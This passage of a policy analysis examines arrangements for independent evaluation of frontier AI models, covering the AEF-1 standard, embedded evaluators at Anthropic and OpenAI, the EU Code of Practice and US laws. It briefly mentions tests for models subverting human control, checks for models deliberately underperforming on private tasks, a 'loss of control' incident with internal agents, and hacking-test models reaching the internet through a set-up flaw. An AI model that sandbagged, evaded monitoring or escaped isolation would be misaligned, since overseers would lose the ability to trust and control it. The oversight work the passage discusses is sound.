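| Analytic autonomy | Control over scope, methods and the presentation of results | Lets developers see the report early, so that they can identify confidential business information |
| Transparent methods and results | The details readers need to interpret the findings | Lists the tests, tools, settings, model versions and length of access |
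| Sensitive information | Dangerous details and protected intellectual property | Doesn't let developers redact text to hide poor results, and states whether redactions affect the conclusions |

The standard calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording is sensible because a team measuring a model's knowledge of viruses needs less access than one looking for hidden goals. But it also lets a developer argue that whatever access it offered was sufficient.

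The guidance on time is more specific, but SecureBio still got only 4 business days with GPT-6 Astra instead of the recommended 20. Because SecureBio disclosed the shortfall, readers could use AEF-1 to help judge the report, but AEF-1 couldn't guarantee SecureBio more time. SecureBio could have refused the work, but then perhaps nobody outside OpenAI would have run its tests before the launch.

A developer can also block publication even when the evaluator controls the analysis. SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and wording in its public reports, but at Anthropic's lowest level of access it needs permission to publish.

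SecureBio has added its own practices to AEF-1. It keeps some tasks private and checks whether models do suspiciously worse on them than on the tasks it has shared. It puts canary strings (unique, easily searchable text) in its tests to detect leaks. It also publishes corrections and reserves the right to decline a developer's request. These practices do more to make a result correct than disclosure alone, and a second version of the standard could include them.

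Adan and colleagues raise the more basic problem that AEF-1 applies only to evaluators who already have access. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. In one joint exercise, led by Singapore and the UK in 2025, Kenya's institute created tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but nothing in the published record shows that it ran any models. Across the cases, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence.

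The paper covers only twelve projects, chosen from those with good public documentation, but its definition of independence is also useful for judging well-funded evaluators. Under that definition, an independent evaluator can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep testing as new models come out, and attack a model without risking loss of access. An evaluator of unreleased models can hardly meet the first condition, whoever funds it, because it needs the developer to give it access.

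### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic was the first developer to act on the September pledges to embed evaluators, choosing Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Accenture's staff will be able to observe models during training and speak directly to the people who build them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

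On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published the open letter on embedded evaluators mentioned earlier. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter set three minimum conditions for independence: frontier AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator has no other significant business with them, and its pay doesn't depend on its findings.

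Accenture struggles to meet the condition on other business. It formed a multiyear partnership with Anthropic in 2025 that involved training 30,000 people to use Claude, and in March 2026 it launched a security product built on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. It also expected its work with major AI partners to more than double in a year. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, which it may be, but NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. The arrangement isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so a different evaluator could check the same models to reduce the conflict.

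METR received much stronger publication rights under its October agreement with Anthropic, as described earlier. OpenAI's November agreements are more restrictive but unusually detailed. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

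Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms for publishing its two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to information from employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report if the only evidence is an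 employee's word.

The headings of OpenAI's announcement list protocols for resolving disputes and for "responsible disclosure periods". Such periods usually give a company time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. They are reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that the company broke its own safety policy, because delay wouldn't make that finding safer to publish.

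OpenAI's four evaluators have different assignments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so a favourable report wouldn't give customers evidence about biological or cyber risks.

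### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has gone further than a pledge, but it has no general requirement for independent evaluation. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they will meet those duties. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious and widespread enough to affect society as a whole, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to testing them internally.

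The Code lets a developer go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. The second is when it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Both exceptions are understandable, because testing every minor update would be wasteful and the field has only a few dozen evaluators. But the developer first judges whether a model is similar enough to the last one, and outsiders might disagree. The second exception works properly only if regulators insist that developers search for evaluators early, because a developer that gives 10 days' notice may well find that none are available.

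A developer that signs the Code also submits a report to the regulator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report should document external evaluations, and developers must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. The regulator can therefore learn about evaluations that the public never sees. It could also compare a developer's account of an evaluation with the evaluator's, if the evaluator's contract allows the evaluator to talk to the regulator.

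Under the Code, developers must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code allows this to mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, without explaining what any of these would involve. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels to fill this gap:

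| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Gray-box | Substantial | State of the art | A model with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

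These levels describe what the evaluator can see, whereas the AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. The European Commission hasn't adopted them in the Code, and matching them to the Code's three terms is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation. If they are right, the least access of the three levels satisfies the Code's "best practice". A developer could then offer black-box access to a far more capable model and still claim to have followed the Code.

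The levels would make reports easier to compare only if everyone used the same definitions. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, which adds a third definition of the term to the two described earlier. Their scheme treats access time separately, with options from no access before release to more than 20 business days. This is sensible because deep access is of little use to a team without time to use it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

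The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules from 2026 would specify that this includes the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the company's employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, supported the draft because clear rules would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access. Under such rules, official evaluators would have a legal right to access that Anthropic and OpenAI currently grant voluntarily.

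Few other countries go as far as the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice. The independent checks mostly come from older rules on finance and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. These reviews protect the institutions' customers and aren't designed to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

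### American laws and the White House accord

California's governor signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reports that SB 813, written by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and that AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators.

These California laws regulate the people who do evaluations but don't require any developer to have its models evaluated. The governor asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate AI audit.

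This order has some advantages. If the state had required audits immediately, developers could have hired anyone willing to call themselves an auditor. A registry will also help customers find evaluators and see who is behind them. But it will help customers choose a good evaluator only if someone checks those listed and can remove any who do poor or dishonest work. The earlier case for a specialised inspector also applies here.

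Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Evaluators would no longer have to wait for companies to invite them, and the 2028 start gives them time to hire and train staff. Because findings about models go out of date so quickly, an annual audit will be better suited to reviewing a company's governance than to evaluating its models.

The FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into federal law. The bill has support from both parties, including from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who called in September for a committee vote. Congress has not passed it, so evaluators have no rights under it yet.

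The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The accord includes companies that hadn't joined the earlier pledges to embed evaluators. But a promise to work with an evaluator is much weaker than a promise of employee-level access, and it may let the companies decide what the work includes.

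OpenAI has already used the accord in this way, describing its November programme as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the description didn't mention Sam Altman's stronger pledge, and he fears the company is walking that pledge back.

Governments can also sue a developer without a special law on evaluators. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Lawsuits like this could make evaluators' private findings newly important, because even OpenAI's contract terms allow disclosure under a court order. Developers might respond by sharing less with evaluators or asking them to put less in writing.

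### The arrangements compared

This table covers the standard, the Code and the contracts whose terms are best known:

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication | Quality checks | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Sufficient for the property under test | The evaluator controls its methods and discloses conflicts | The evaluator controls the text but withholds sensitive details | Disclosure of methods and results | None, because it is voluntary |
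| OpenAI's published contract terms | Public or production-ready models by default, more when necessary | Pay never depends on results | OpenAI's written approval, with some exceptions for released models | OpenAI checks factual accuracy | OpenAI can enforce confidentiality |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | METR takes no payment | No approval needed; limited redactions | None announced | Anthropic can end the access |
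| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | Redactions, but not to hide unfavourable findings | None announced | OpenAI can refuse further access |
| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" access, information and time | Qualified external evaluators | The developer documents evaluations for the regulator | The developer keeps records for ten years | Any penalty would fall on the developer |

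The arrangements are weakest in the last two columns. None of them has an outsider re-check the evaluator's work or penalises an evaluator for missing something obvious. Evaluators face sanctions only for saying too much or for losing the developer's goodwill.

### Are the rules too weak?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. SecureBio's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports his point, because SecureBio didn't get enough time even though a published standard supported its position.

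Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test their models for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists worries that developers could shop around for a favourable evaluator, as bond issuers did for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A legal duty to hire an evaluator could make this worse by creating reluctant customers who want the cheapest report that satisfies the law.

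Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection to legal requirements in general. He told Jefferson Public Radio that companies that commission an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that evaluators then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly support audits, also list the risk of a "checkbox exercise" among the field's most urgent challenges.

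O'Shaughnessy's argument is strongest against laws that prescribe particular tests, since a developer could train its models to pass them and the tests would soon be out of date. It is weaker against rules on access, time and publication. For example, a minimum of 20 business days would help an evaluator even if the developer complied reluctantly. Lawmakers could therefore set those conditions and leave the choice of methods to evaluators.

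### Cost, leaks and accidents

Longer evaluations with deeper access also place a greater burden on developers. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company has to assign employees to oversee the evaluators, and that a long evaluation could interfere with its release schedule. Twenty business days is four weeks, a long time if a competitor is about to launch. The developer can shorten the delay by giving evaluators earlier checkpoints and leaving only the final checks for the end. It can also appoint one person to deal with evaluators, or use standard terms so that its lawyers don't negotiate every contract from scratch.

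A shortage of skills may be harder to overcome than the expense. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. If a law required such evaluations of every developer, only a few large firms might be able to provide them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities shouldn't control oversight.

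Developers have some reason to fear leaks. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's word choices may be able to work out details of its design, such as its size. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters could learn to bypass them. People who work with several developers might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

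Other industries let outsiders see secrets under strict controls, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on company premises and logs of every file they open. Evaluators can also use an API that returns some of a model's internal data without letting them copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues think these measures are probably enough, though some newer tools are still awkward. Secure enclaves, for example, let people analyse data without seeing all of it, but require every party to be online at the same time. RUSI (2026) similarly proposes a common set of access tiers with security controls.

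Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the responsibility on developers, arguing in September that a company shouldn't release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. This is a fair principle for products, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which involved agents that OpenAI was running internally. The Frontier Model Forum takes a middle position and supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", though its members would presumably decide when they are appropriate.

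Evaluators can cause accidents too. In a case OpenAI disclosed, Irregular was running hacking tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a mistake in the set-up let the models reach it. Laws that require more testing of dangerous capabilities will create more opportunities for such mistakes. Contracts should therefore require evaluators to prove that the test environment is isolated before testing starts, and state who must stop the test and notify any victims if the isolation fails.
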